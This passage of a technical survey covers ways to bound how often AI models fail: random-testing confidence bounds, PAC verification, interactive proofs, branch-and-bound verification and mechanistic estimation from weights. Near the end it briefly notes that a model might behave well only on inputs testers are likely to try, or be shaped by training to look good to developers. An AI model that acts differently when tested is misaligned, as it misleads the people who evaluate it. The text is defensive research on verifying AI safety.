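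More recent work applies the same statistics to other parts of a language model system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats repeated answers to one prompt, at one temperature, as the pass-or-fail tests. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers guardrails, which are language models that screen inputs and block malicious ones. A guardrail's instructions affect how many attacks it misses, so a developer will want to try many versions of them and keep the best. The version with the best test result may have been lucky, so the method computes a Clopper–Pearson upper limit for each version with δ divided by the number of versions. For 100 versions at 95% overall confidence, a version that misses no attacks in n tests gets a limit of about 7.6/n instead of 3/n.

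### Three assumptions behind the numbers

All of these bounds assume that the draws are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing trained controllers in simulation, meets this condition by resetting the simulator before each run and drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances. Prompts are harder to keep independent. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 templates and uses a program to produce 3,000 variations of each, for 3 million prompts. If all variations of a template tend to pass or fail together, the test gives little more information than 1,000 independent draws. If no prompt fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is then about 0.3%, rather than the one in a million that 3 million independent draws would give.

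A bound also applies only to one set of weights, one temperature and one system prompt. Nazeri and colleagues' results at two temperatures show how much a single setting can matter. After an update, a new bound requires new tests on new inputs. If a developer trains a model on the prompts it failed and then repeats the same test, a result with no failures provides almost no evidence about the rest of D.

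Finally, the judge must be accurate. People can review the answers it flags to rule out false alarms, but a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests. Missed failures are worse because nobody reviews the answers the judge passes. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the true bound on p is twice the reported one.

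*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson rule to put an upper limit on a judge's error rate, which requires a sample of cases with known correct labels. The audit in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* covered 100 outputs. Even if the judge had labelled all 100 correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate would still be about 3%. The failure rates measured in that paper are also sensitive to how the judge distinguishes safe answers from answers that should have been refusals, so part of the uncertainty is about what counts as a failure.

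### The limit for very high reliability

Long before language models, engineers met the main limit of random testing, which is that very low failure rates take too long to confirm. Some aircraft systems are required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish such reliability for software. They also considered running several independently written programs and choosing the output by majority vote. Such a system has very high calculated reliability if the programs fail independently, but confirming that they do would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

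Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a different argument. Suppose someone considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely before testing. After n clean tests, the probability that the next n tests will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A large company can afford three million tests, but may not be able to afford the three billion needed for an ε of one in a billion, particularly if each test is a long task with many steps. For failures that rare, developers turn to guided sampling or records of real use.

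Another response is to combine the tests with other evidence. Suppose a developer has good reason to be 90% sure, before any testing, that p is exactly zero, perhaps because of a proof that might contain a mistake. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of the probability is all on values of p just above one in a million. By Bayes' rule, about 750,000 clean tests then raise the probability that p is at most one in a million to 95%. Reaching 95% confidence from tests alone would take 3 million, but that 95% describes how often the test would reject a bad model, not a degree of belief about this one.

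The saving depends entirely on the initial belief. Being 90% sure only that p is at most one in a million does not help in the worst case, where p is either exactly at that limit or just above it, because tests that find no failures hardly distinguish the two. The developer needs a reason to think that p is far below the limit. Littlewood and Strigini warned that for the most demanding targets, almost all of the assurance would have to come from such prior beliefs. A proof can justify such a belief for a small network. For a language model that samples its answers, p is rarely exactly zero, and good behaviour in earlier models is weak evidence about a new one.

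## PAC-style verification of regions and whole input distributions

A random test supports one claim, which the tester must choose before drawing the sample. If 3,000 draws produce 30 failures, the tester could define a set of inputs that contains all the passes and none of the failures, then use the rule of three to bound the failure rate on that set at 0.1%. That bound would be worthless, because the tester chose the set to exclude the observed failures. Dividing δ among the candidate claims solves this problem for a hundred candidates, but not for infinitely many.

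PAC verification allows the tester to choose after seeing the sample. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the theory of machine learning, where a learner also picks a rule after looking at the data. The general form of the guarantee is:

> With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the result computed from it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new draws from D.

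"Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The result can be a formula that predicts the model's scores, a table of safe distances or a list of safe regions. The more freedom the tester has in choosing it, the larger the sample must be. A single-rate test, such as PROVERO or the one in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), only checks whether the failure rate in one region is below a limit.

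### Verifying a simple model fitted to the network

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, describe DeepPAC, a black-box tool that replaces the network with a simpler function near one picture. An image classifier gives every label a score and picks the highest. DeepPAC works with the score difference, which is a wrong label's score minus the correct label's, so a negative value means that the correct label wins. The tool proceeds as follows:

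1. Draw random pictures from the region around the original and record the score differences.
2. Fit a linear function to them with the smallest possible margin λ, so that the function is within λ of the network's score difference on every sampled picture.
3. Compute the function's highest value anywhere in the region. This is easy because a linear function peaks where every pixel is at one end of its allowed range.
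4. Certify the region if that value plus λ is below zero.

The sample size comes from scenario optimisation, a method that the control engineers Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi published in 2006. Ideally the function would stay within λ of the network at every point of the region, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. The tool imposes only the sampled ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function then breaks at most a share ε of all the constraints, provided that the number of samples is at least

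> (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + number of fitted values).

The number of fitted values matters because at most four constraints determine the solution of a linear program with four unknowns. The remaining samples then test a function chosen without them.

One worked example uses a network with two labels and two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The tool fits three coefficients and λ, so it needs 2,182 samples for an ε of 1% and a δ of 0.1%. The fitted function is about −22.4 + 2.8x₁ − 9.1x₂, with a λ of 9.8. The function's highest value is −10.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Adding λ gives −0.7, which is below zero, so the tool certifies the region.

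The certificate implies only that p is at most 1% for the network itself. A plain test in which all 2,182 samples passed would have given a tighter limit, 0.32%, at the same confidence. DeepPAC's advantage is that it uses the scores, which show how close the network comes to failing. The fitted function must also stay negative in the corners of the region, where random draws almost never land.

In tests on 12 digit-recognition networks, PROVERO usually certified changes of more than 100 steps out of 255 per pixel, although a standard attack had succeeded with smaller changes. PROVERO allows some failures, so the attack's success doesn't make its verdicts wrong. DeepPAC's limits mostly fell between the largest change ERAN could prove safe and the smallest at which the attack worked. Li and colleagues conclude that DeepPAC is more accurate. It does estimate the worst-case limit better, but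 it doesn't guarantee that limit.

Larger inputs need many more fitted values. Digit images with 784 pixels and ten labels require 7,065 coefficients as well as λ, so the formula gives 1.4 million samples for the same ε and δ. DeepPAC reduces the number of samples by fitting in stages. It fixes most coefficients using an early sample, then draws a new sample and refits only the most important ones. Refitting 50 coefficients and λ takes about 11,600 new samples, because the formula counts only values fitted to the new sample. Badly chosen early coefficients make λ larger and certification harder, but don't invalidate the guarantee.

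The team also tested two networks with about 25 million parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, allowing changes of up to 4 steps per pixel. With 121,600 samples per picture and ten possible labels, DeepPAC certified 30 of 50 pictures for one network and 29 for the other. With 1,000 labels, it certified only 10 and 6. To save time with 1,000 labels, it made a single comparison between the correct label and the best of the others, and a linear function fits this difference less well.

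A failed certification can also reveal a fault. For a picture of a dandelion on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, the fitted function rose above zero. The altered picture that maximized the function was a real adversarial example, which the service labelled "sky".

### Covering every large region with one sample

DeepPAC certifies the region around one picture, whereas *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) certifies a classifier over its whole input distribution. It uses a tool from geometry called an ε-net. For a given family of regions, an ε-net is a set of points that includes at least one point from every region that has probability ε or more. If a region in the family contains none of the points, its probability must be below ε. This holds for all the regions at once, so the tester can choose a region after the points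 are fixed.

For each sampled picture, the method records the network's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A tester can then pick any confidence κ and distance ρ, and check whether any sampled picture has confidence of at least κ and an adversarial example closer than ρ. If none does, such pictures make up less than a share ε of D. Confidence matters because a classifier with more than one label must have boundaries between them, and no picture right next to a boundary can be robust.

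A random sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

> s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s)),

apart from a correction that is negligible at the sizes used here. The number d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of regions is. It is the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. Here d is 2. With three pictures, any region that includes both the least confident one and the one with the largest distance must also include the third. The sample size therefore does not depend on the size of the pictures, the number of labels or the network.

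The two formulas show how the cost rises with the tester's freedom. For an ε of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, they give:

| What the tester may choose after seeing the sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one claim fixed in advance, no failures allowed | 691 |
| A linear function with 4 fitted values | 2,182 |
| Any confidence and any distance | about 7,500 |
| A linear function with 51 fitted values | about 11,600 |
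| A linear function with 7,066 fitted values | about 1.4 million |

In their main experiments, Blohm and colleagues set ε to 0.01%, which required 989,534 pictures per run. They wanted an upper limit on the share of confidently labeled pictures (those with confidence κ or more) that have an adversarial example within ρ. This limit is ε divided by the smallest fraction of pictures that such a claim may cover. They set that fraction at 1%, which gives a limit of 0.01% / 1% = 1%.

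The output is a table that gives a safe distance for each level of the network's confidence in a picture. The chance that a future picture from D has an adversarial example closer than the distance in the table is below ε times the number of steps in the table. The tables had between 3 and 60 steps, so this chance is below 0.6%.

The claim about each picture's surroundings is still universal, so it needs a separate tool to measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example. One tool, auto_LiRPA, proves that no adversarial example lies within the distance it reports. It is slow, so those runs used 31,635 pictures and a looser limit of 5% instead of 1%. The other runs used PGD, a standard attack, and recorded how far it had to change a picture before the label changed. These distances may be too large because a better attack might find closer adversarial examples, and sampling more pictures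 would not correct that error.

Separate test pictures were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks. The other 19 runs were inconsistent partly because the team had no fresh pictures and added random noise to existing ones instead. For one network, five of the six inconsistent runs used the same portion of the data. After excluding the cases they could explain this way, the team counted 5 inconsistent runs in 180, or 2.8%, compared with a δ of 1%.

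They also proved how the bound weakens when the tester samples from the wrong distribution. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and real distributions assign to any event. In the runs with nearly a million pictures, a Λ of 0.1 percentage points would raise the bound from 1% to about 12%, and a Λ of one percentage point would leave no bound.

### Pairs of nearby inputs

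The probabilistic robustness that Mangal and colleagues defined in 2019 also covers a whole distribution, but it concerns pairs of inputs drawn from D that are close together. They propose checking it by running two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair becomes one input to a larger network. A violation is a pair whose outputs are too far apart. An analysis of the weights works backwards from such outputs to a set of regions that contains every violating pair. The regions also contain harmless pairs, so estimating how often violations occur requires random draws inside them. The paper has no experiments. In practice, two random photographs almost never differ by only a few steps per pixel, so a tester who drew pairs independently would have to discard nearly all of them.

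In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues avoid this by drawing one input from D and the second from near the first. Their D is a probabilistic program, which generates an input through a series of random choices that depend on one another. It produces handwritten-looking characters in 50 classes, whereas uniformly random pixels would almost never form a character. Each character has its own local failure probability, so they chose a threshold t and estimated the share of characters whose local failure probability is at most t.

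For one of the most accurate networks at this task, the local failure probability met a threshold of at most 10⁻⁵ for about 95% of characters, 10⁻¹⁰ for 86% and 10⁻¹⁵ for 74%. It therefore lies between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ for about 12% of characters. Random noise would almost never reveal these failures, but an attacker searching for them might. Plain sampling, with 100,000 noisy copies per character, covered only 25 characters in two hours and found no failures that could help test the two lower thresholds.

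The team's own algorithm, ACE, handled 800 characters in slightly less time. It measured the local failure probability of 60 characters by guided sampling and predicted the rest from 200 noisy copies each. The predictions assume that the gaps between the network's scores roughly follow a normal curve, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the noise grows. The PAC guarantee covers only the error from sampling characters. Even if every local probability were exact, Hoeffding's inequality would put the share estimated from 800 characters within about five percentage points of the true share at 95% confidence. Prediction errors add to this sampling error, and drawing more characters would not remove them.

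### Learning where a network behaves well

A tester may also want to know which inputs produce good behaviour. The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that lead to it. If engineers know the preimage of a safe action, they can switch to a backup controller whenever an input falls outside it. Marzari and colleagues learn an approximation of the preimage made of boxes, each of which sets a lower and an upper limit on every input variable.

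The program RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by the network's behaviour on them and trains many small decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and the program keeps the boxes that contain only good inputs. It then tests each remaining box on 1,379 new inputs, the number needed for a δ of 0.1% and an allowed error of 0.5%, and discards the box if any input fails.

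RF-ProVe was tested on networks that control simulated vehicles. In the hardest task, where one aircraft joins another in formation, it covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in about a minute. A tool with sound bounds covered 79% with 1,002 boxes in 11 minutes. About 0.3% of RF-ProVe's region lay outside the preimage, compared with none for the sound tool. Without the second round of sampling, the error was 3.4%. RF-ProVe had selected the boxes because they appeared to have little error in the first samples, so those samples could not be used to estimate the boxes' error reliably.

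Two details weaken the guarantee. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, not to all boxes jointly. Dividing δ among 32,000 candidate boxes would fix this, and would raise the number of inputs needed per box only from 1,379 to about 3,450. The program also accepts a box without drawing new inputs if the box already contains 1,379 training inputs, even though those inputs helped to select the box.

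### Checking a seller's claim with the seller's help

The term "PAC verification" has another meaning. Jonathan Shafer's 2026 lecture slides, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, illustrate it with a seller who offers a buyer a trained model. If the model is wrong 15% of the time, the buyer can confirm this with a random test but can't tell from the figure alone whether the model is good. An error rate of 15% may be close to the best possible on a hard task but would be poor on an easy one.

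*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defines a procedure that lets a buyer check a seller's model. The two exchange messages, and the buyer also draws a few labelled samples from the distribution D. The goal is a model whose error is at most ε above that of the best model in a given class. With high probability, an honest seller must succeed in providing such a model, and a dishonest seller must fail to get a worse one accepted, even with unlimited computing power.

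The difficult part is showing that no model in the class does much better. Suppose the class contains every rule that approves applicants who score above some cut-off, and the seller's rule has an error of 15%. The seller can point out that 14% of all applicants score below 40 but should be approved, and that another 14% score above 60 but should be refused. Any cut-off above 40 is wrong about the first group, and any cut-off below 60 is wrong about the second. Every cut-off therefore has an error of at least 14%, and the buyer only has to check the two percentages to confirm this.

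For a class that combines many cut-offs, a buyer with the seller's help needs only about the square root of the number of samples it would need to estimate the best possible error by itself. For another class, the seller needs labels for inputs it chooses, while the buyer needs labels only for random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which verifying takes almost as many samples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for more classes of functions on bit strings, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Mutreja and Shafer extended the idea to more general statistical algorithms. All the classes with worked-out protocols are far simpler than a large neural network.

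The seller's help matters less for the claim p ≤ ε. That claim sets a fixed limit instead of comparing the model with the best alternative, so the buyer can check it by random testing. A model proven to be nearly the best in its class may still be unsafe, since even the best one may fail too often.

### Answers that come with a proof

All of these guarantees are averages over D, so a user can't determine from them whether a particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to prove each answer to a verifier, a separate program that accepts or rejects the proof.

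For example, suppose a model outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, along with the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the right-hand side, so it can't be larger than 18. No wrong answer can pass this check, regardless of who chose the question or how the model was trained.

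A self-proving model has two guarantees. The first is average-case, meaning that with high probability over inputs drawn from the distribution D, the model gives a correct answer and proves it to a verifier. The second, soundness, holds for every input. It means that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with at most a very small probability, taken over the verifier's own random choices. An adversary who picks the inputs can break the first guarantee but not the second, so the user may get no accepted answer but will almost never get a wrong answer that the verifier has accepted.

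This restores something close to a universal claim, but the claim is about the model and verifier together and covers only accepted answers. It requires a definition of correctness precise enough for a proof. Arithmetic has such a definition, but nobody has a procedure for proving that a reply gives no usable help with a crime. If a trained judge replaced the verifier, the judge's error rate would again be an average over some distribution, and an adversary could search for replies it misjudges.

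## Calculating failure probabilities from a model's weights

A universal proof about part of the input set gives a bound on p. If a verification tool proves that a model never fails in a region with probability 60% under D, then p is at most 40%. If it also proves that the model always fails in another region, which has probability 1% under D, then p is at least 1%. Both bounds are sound, but proving them requires white-box access to the model.

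### Branch and bound for probabilities

A search method called branch and bound can make these limits steadily tighter. The tool starts with the whole input set as one undecided region and then repeats three steps:

1. Split an undecided region into smaller pieces.
2. Try to prove that each piece is safe (no input in it fails) or unsafe (every input in it fails). A piece with neither proof stays undecided.
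3. Add up the probabilities. The lower limit on p is the total for the unsafe pieces. The upper limit is that total plus the total for the undecided pieces.

Suppose the inputs are points (x, y) in a square with sides of length 1, D is uniform, and the model fails when x + y is above 1.9. The failing points form a small triangle in the top right corner with an area of 0.005, so p is 0.005. A smaller square inside the input set is safe if x + y is at most 1.9 at its own top right corner, and unsafe if x + y is above 1.9 at its bottom left corner. If the tool cuts every undecided square into four equal squares in each round, it gets these results:

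| Round | Undecided squares | Interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 to 0.0156 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 to 0.0117 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.0029 to 0.0098 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.0037 to 0.0068 |
| 7 | 25 | 0.0040 to 0.0056 |
| 8 | 51 | 0.0046 to 0.0054 |

The tool has proved p ≤ 1% after checking 28 squares in five rounds. By round 8, it has checked 208 squares and also refuted p ≤ 0.4%. A uniform grid of the same fineness has 65,536 squares.

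The undecided squares all lie along the line where x + y equals 1.9, so their number roughly doubles each time their sides halve. With three inputs the boundary is a surface, and the number of undecided pieces roughly quadruples. With d inputs the number grows by a factor of about 2^(d−1) per round. That factor is 16 for five inputs, and for a picture with 784 pixels it is so large that the method is impractical.

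Proving a piece safe is easy for a simple sum but harder for a network. Most of the tools use linear bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU with two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU's input z is between −1 and 1, its output is never below 0 and never above (z + 1)/2. The tool carries these lines through the layers to get two linear functions of the network's input, one never above the network's output and one never below it. It then uses the extremes of these functions to check whether the output stays on one side of the failure threshold across the whole piece. The lines fit more tightly after each split because the pieces are smaller.

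### Tools and their results

PROVEN, an early method published by Lily Weng and colleagues in 2019, uses the two linear functions without any splitting. Suppose a network fails when its score is below zero, and its inputs contain noise that follows a normal curve. A linear function of these inputs also follows a normal curve, so the chance that it falls below zero is easy to calculate. If the lower function's average is three of its standard deviations above zero and the upper function's average is four of its own, then p is between 0.003% and 0.135%. If ε falls inside this interval, the result is inconclusive because PROVEN cannot narrow the interval.

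BaB-prob, the 2025 tool by Wang and Tsiotras, adds the splitting, but on the network's ReLUs instead of its inputs. Each split separates the inputs that turn one ReLU on from those that leave it off. Within each branch, that ReLU is linear and needs no approximation, so the bounds on later layers tighten. Once every ReLU in a branch is fixed as on or off, the upper and lower functions coincide. The tool therefore always gives an answer eventually, although the number of branches can double with every ReLU.

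Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with PROVEN and with a tool that splits the inputs. In each test case, the tools had to determine whether a property held with a probability of at least 95%, so ε was 5%. The table gives the share of cases that each tool settled within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it shows the better result from two versions.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob |
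|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Photographs, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| Photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting the inputs works better with five inputs but much worse with hundreds. BaB-prob averaged 7 seconds on the larger photograph network, which has nearly 13 million weights, and 65 seconds on the larger digit network.

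BaB-prob stops as soon as its interval is entirely above or below 95%, so these results don't show how narrow the intervals could become. To save time, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each branch by random sampling. Their verdicts therefore have a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases, rather than the certainty that a sound bound would provide. A black-box tester could support the same claim with the same confidence by running 180 random tests without a failure.

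*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returned to splitting the inputs but chose the cuts more carefully. It divides the inputs into boxes called probabilistic hulls, which are aligned with the inputs' normal distribution so that the probability of each box is a simple product. The program takes the undecided box with the highest probability, runs the network on random points inside it and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the failure threshold. It then fits a decision tree to these points, cuts the box where the tree splits, and uses linear bound propagation to try to prove each new box safe or unsafe. The random points only influence where the cuts go, so the bounds remain correct even if an unlucky sample slows the program down.

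They tested the program on nine of the aircraft networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. It took 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor and produced final intervals between 0.015 and 0.076 wide. ProbStar, an earlier tool running in parallel on ordinary processors, took 145 to 747 seconds and produced intervals between 0.046 and 0.120 wide. Simply halving each box along its longest side had not finished after two hours on any of the nine. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs, the new program took 13 to 34 seconds, but its intervals were between 0.08 and 0.65 wide, and the widest gives very little information about p.

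For one aircraft network, the interval for p ran from 2.8% to 7.7%, which proves that the network violates any claim with an ε below 2.8%. For another network, it ran from 0 to 1.5%. About 200 random tests without a failure would support the same upper limit with 95% confidence. The intervals are this wide because the program stops splitting a box once its probability is below one in 100,000. A width of 0.076 means at least 7,600 such boxes were still undecided. Supporting an ε of one in a million would require the undecided boxes to have a total probability below one in a million.

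These networks are tiny compared with frontier models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, has more than 600 times as many weights as the largest network in the BaB-prob tests, and the largest openly available models have about a trillion. Because computing p exactly is #P-hard, no tool is likely to be fast on every network. All of these methods also need a D with a formula for the probability of a region of inputs, and nobody has such a formula for the prompts that people write. Wadhwa and colleagues' sound bounds for language models avoid this problem because they cover only the randomness in a model's answer to a given prompt.

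### Estimates that use the weights without a proof

Researchers can also estimate p from the weights without proving how accurate the estimate is. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, calls this mechanistic estimation. The center hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate, even if the catastrophe is too rare to appear in any sample.

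The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how using a model's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate p. Suppose an automatic detector labels an answer catastrophic only if all three of its conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, then p is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find one such answer, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in total.

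This reduction in samples depends entirely on the conditions being independent. Suppose the other two conditions are both true in one of every thousand cases where the first is true. Then p is 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate. The 3 million samples would include only about three cases where the first condition is true, so they would almost certainly not reveal the dependence. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with programs that vote. The evidence for independence has to come from the model's internal structure.

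### The matching sampling principle

The Center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that calculation can always do at least as well as random sampling. It applies to the average output of any network. If the network includes a detector that outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this average is p. The principle says that every network architecture has an estimator, and that every setting of the weights has an explanation of its structure, which may be about as long as the weights themselves. Given the weights and the explanation, the estimator must meet three conditions for every n:

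- **Running time:** It takes at most about as long as running the network on n inputs.
- **Error:** Its squared error is at most V/n, where V is the variance of the network's output over random inputs. This is the average squared error of a random sample of n inputs.
- **Method:** It is mechanistic.

An explanation could satisfy the principle as stated just by containing the answer. The Center prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context, which is drawn at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator must then be accurate on average over contexts, and a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

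Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If p is one in a million and n is 10,000, the typical error of a random sample is one in 100,000, or ten times p, so guessing zero would be more accurate. The Center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every possible network would do far better on trained ones, because training gives them structure that the estimator can use. This is a hope that doesn't follow from the principle. The Center also accepts that for some networks and values of n, the best mechanistic estimate will be only slightly better than sampling.

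"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the Center's informal rule is that an estimator must never assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a network takes strings of 30 bits, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then checks 100 strings and finds an output of 1 on each. Someone testing strings at random would conclude from these results that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 strings it has checked and return 100/2³⁰, about one in ten million, unless the explanation gave a reason for the pattern. The rule is meant for models that might behave well only on the inputs that testers are likely to try.

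Covariance propagation is the simplest useful example of a mechanistic method. It describes each layer by the averages and variances of its units and by their covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together. From these it calculates the same quantities for the next layer, treating every layer as if it followed a normal distribution. Take a network with one input x from a standard normal curve and two ReLUs that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum, and the model fails if it is above 3. The calculation runs as follows:

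1. Each ReLU's output has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34.
2. The covariance of the two is −0.16, because one is always off when the other is on.
3. The sum has an average of 0.80 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36.
4. A normal curve with this average and variance is above 3 about 0.013% of the time, so this is the estimate of p.

This calculation doesn't run the network on any input. It gets the output's average and variance right but underestimates p. The output is the distance of x from zero, which is above 3 about 0.27% of the time, 20 times the estimate. The whole error comes from treating the output as normally distributed, and such errors are usually worst for rare events.

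### Results on random networks

A more accurate version, cumulant propagation, also tracks how far each layer departs from a normal distribution. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances. Those of third order and higher are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure the departure from it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer.

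They proved that their best version needs less computation than sampling to reach the same average squared error, by a factor equal to the number of units per layer. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomials in place of ReLUs and a fairly strict target for the error. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

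Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then a small probability. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about one in 57 million. Sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695. These errors are averages over many random networks, so they don't bound the error for a particular network.

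The estimate can also be used as a training objective, because it changes smoothly with the weights. The team trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate one with 16 by minimising the estimated difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems in which the answer is the average of a product of many random factors. One such problem is estimating the probability that a random point satisfies a list of random linear conditions, which is also the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. The method multiplies in one condition at a time and, after each step, replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial. It then calculates the exact average of the final polynomial. Similar methods estimate the share of assignments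 that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. These methods only have to match the error of sampling, on average over random formulas, so they are consistent with the #P-hardness of exact counting.

### The 2026 estimation challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, opened a public competition to improve these results. Entrants wrote programs that took the weights of a random network and estimated the average output of each unit in the last layer. Any method was allowed. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to use no sampling.

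The networks in the first main phase had 32 layers of 256 units, and the computing budget allowed about 65,000 runs of each network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in this phase tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive.

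*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that small errors in the estimated averages accumulate with depth because they pass from layer to layer with almost no damping. The gain from the organisers' own third-order cumulant method fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32. Calculation from the weights was still useful in combination with sampling. The published entry with the lowest error before adjustment for the amount of computation first used a quick normal approximation to find units that were almost always on or almost always off, then concentrated its samples on the rest. The top-ranked entrants published nothing, so the survey doesn't cover their methods.

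The first phase shows that for deep networks, even random ones, the known mechanistic methods were not yet competitive on their own. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is about the best possible estimator.

### Trained networks and real inputs

Safety claims are about trained models, but nearly all of these results are about random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the results to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so if the Center could update an accurate estimate after each training step, it would end with an accurate estimate for the trained network. No method for making these updates exists yet. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current method drops them. As of 2025, the Center's most advanced work on trained networks was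 a partial solution for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. On small trained language models, Wu and Hilton got better estimates from guided sampling than from a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

Another objection is that the matching sampling principle is only about whether a good explanation exists, and an explanation is useless if nobody can find it. The Alignment Research Center responds with a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm tracks the training process and builds the explanation alongside the model. The Center conjectures that this takes no more computation than training, so the total computation would at most roughly double. In the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers concedes that the group has no complete way of describing structure and doesn't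 fully understand a single non-trivial example.

Calculating failure probabilities may require observing the model's training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If somebody scrambled a model's weights this way, analysing the finished weights would be no better than black-box testing. The Center therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. This could work for a developer who trains the model, but a regulator or customer who receives only the weights would not have the record. The estimator also isn't required to verify the explanation it receives, so a dishonest developer could supply a false one and obtain a reassuring estimate.

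The choice of input distribution D is also unresolved. The proofs assume normally distributed inputs or random bits, but a chatbot's inputs are what people type. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding a generative model that turns random noise into realistic inputs for the network, then analysing the two as one network. The generative model still has to be learned from real data. The center accepts this in its 2026 overview and argues that sampling is safe for learning about the inputs, because the natural world has not been shaped to fool developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to them.

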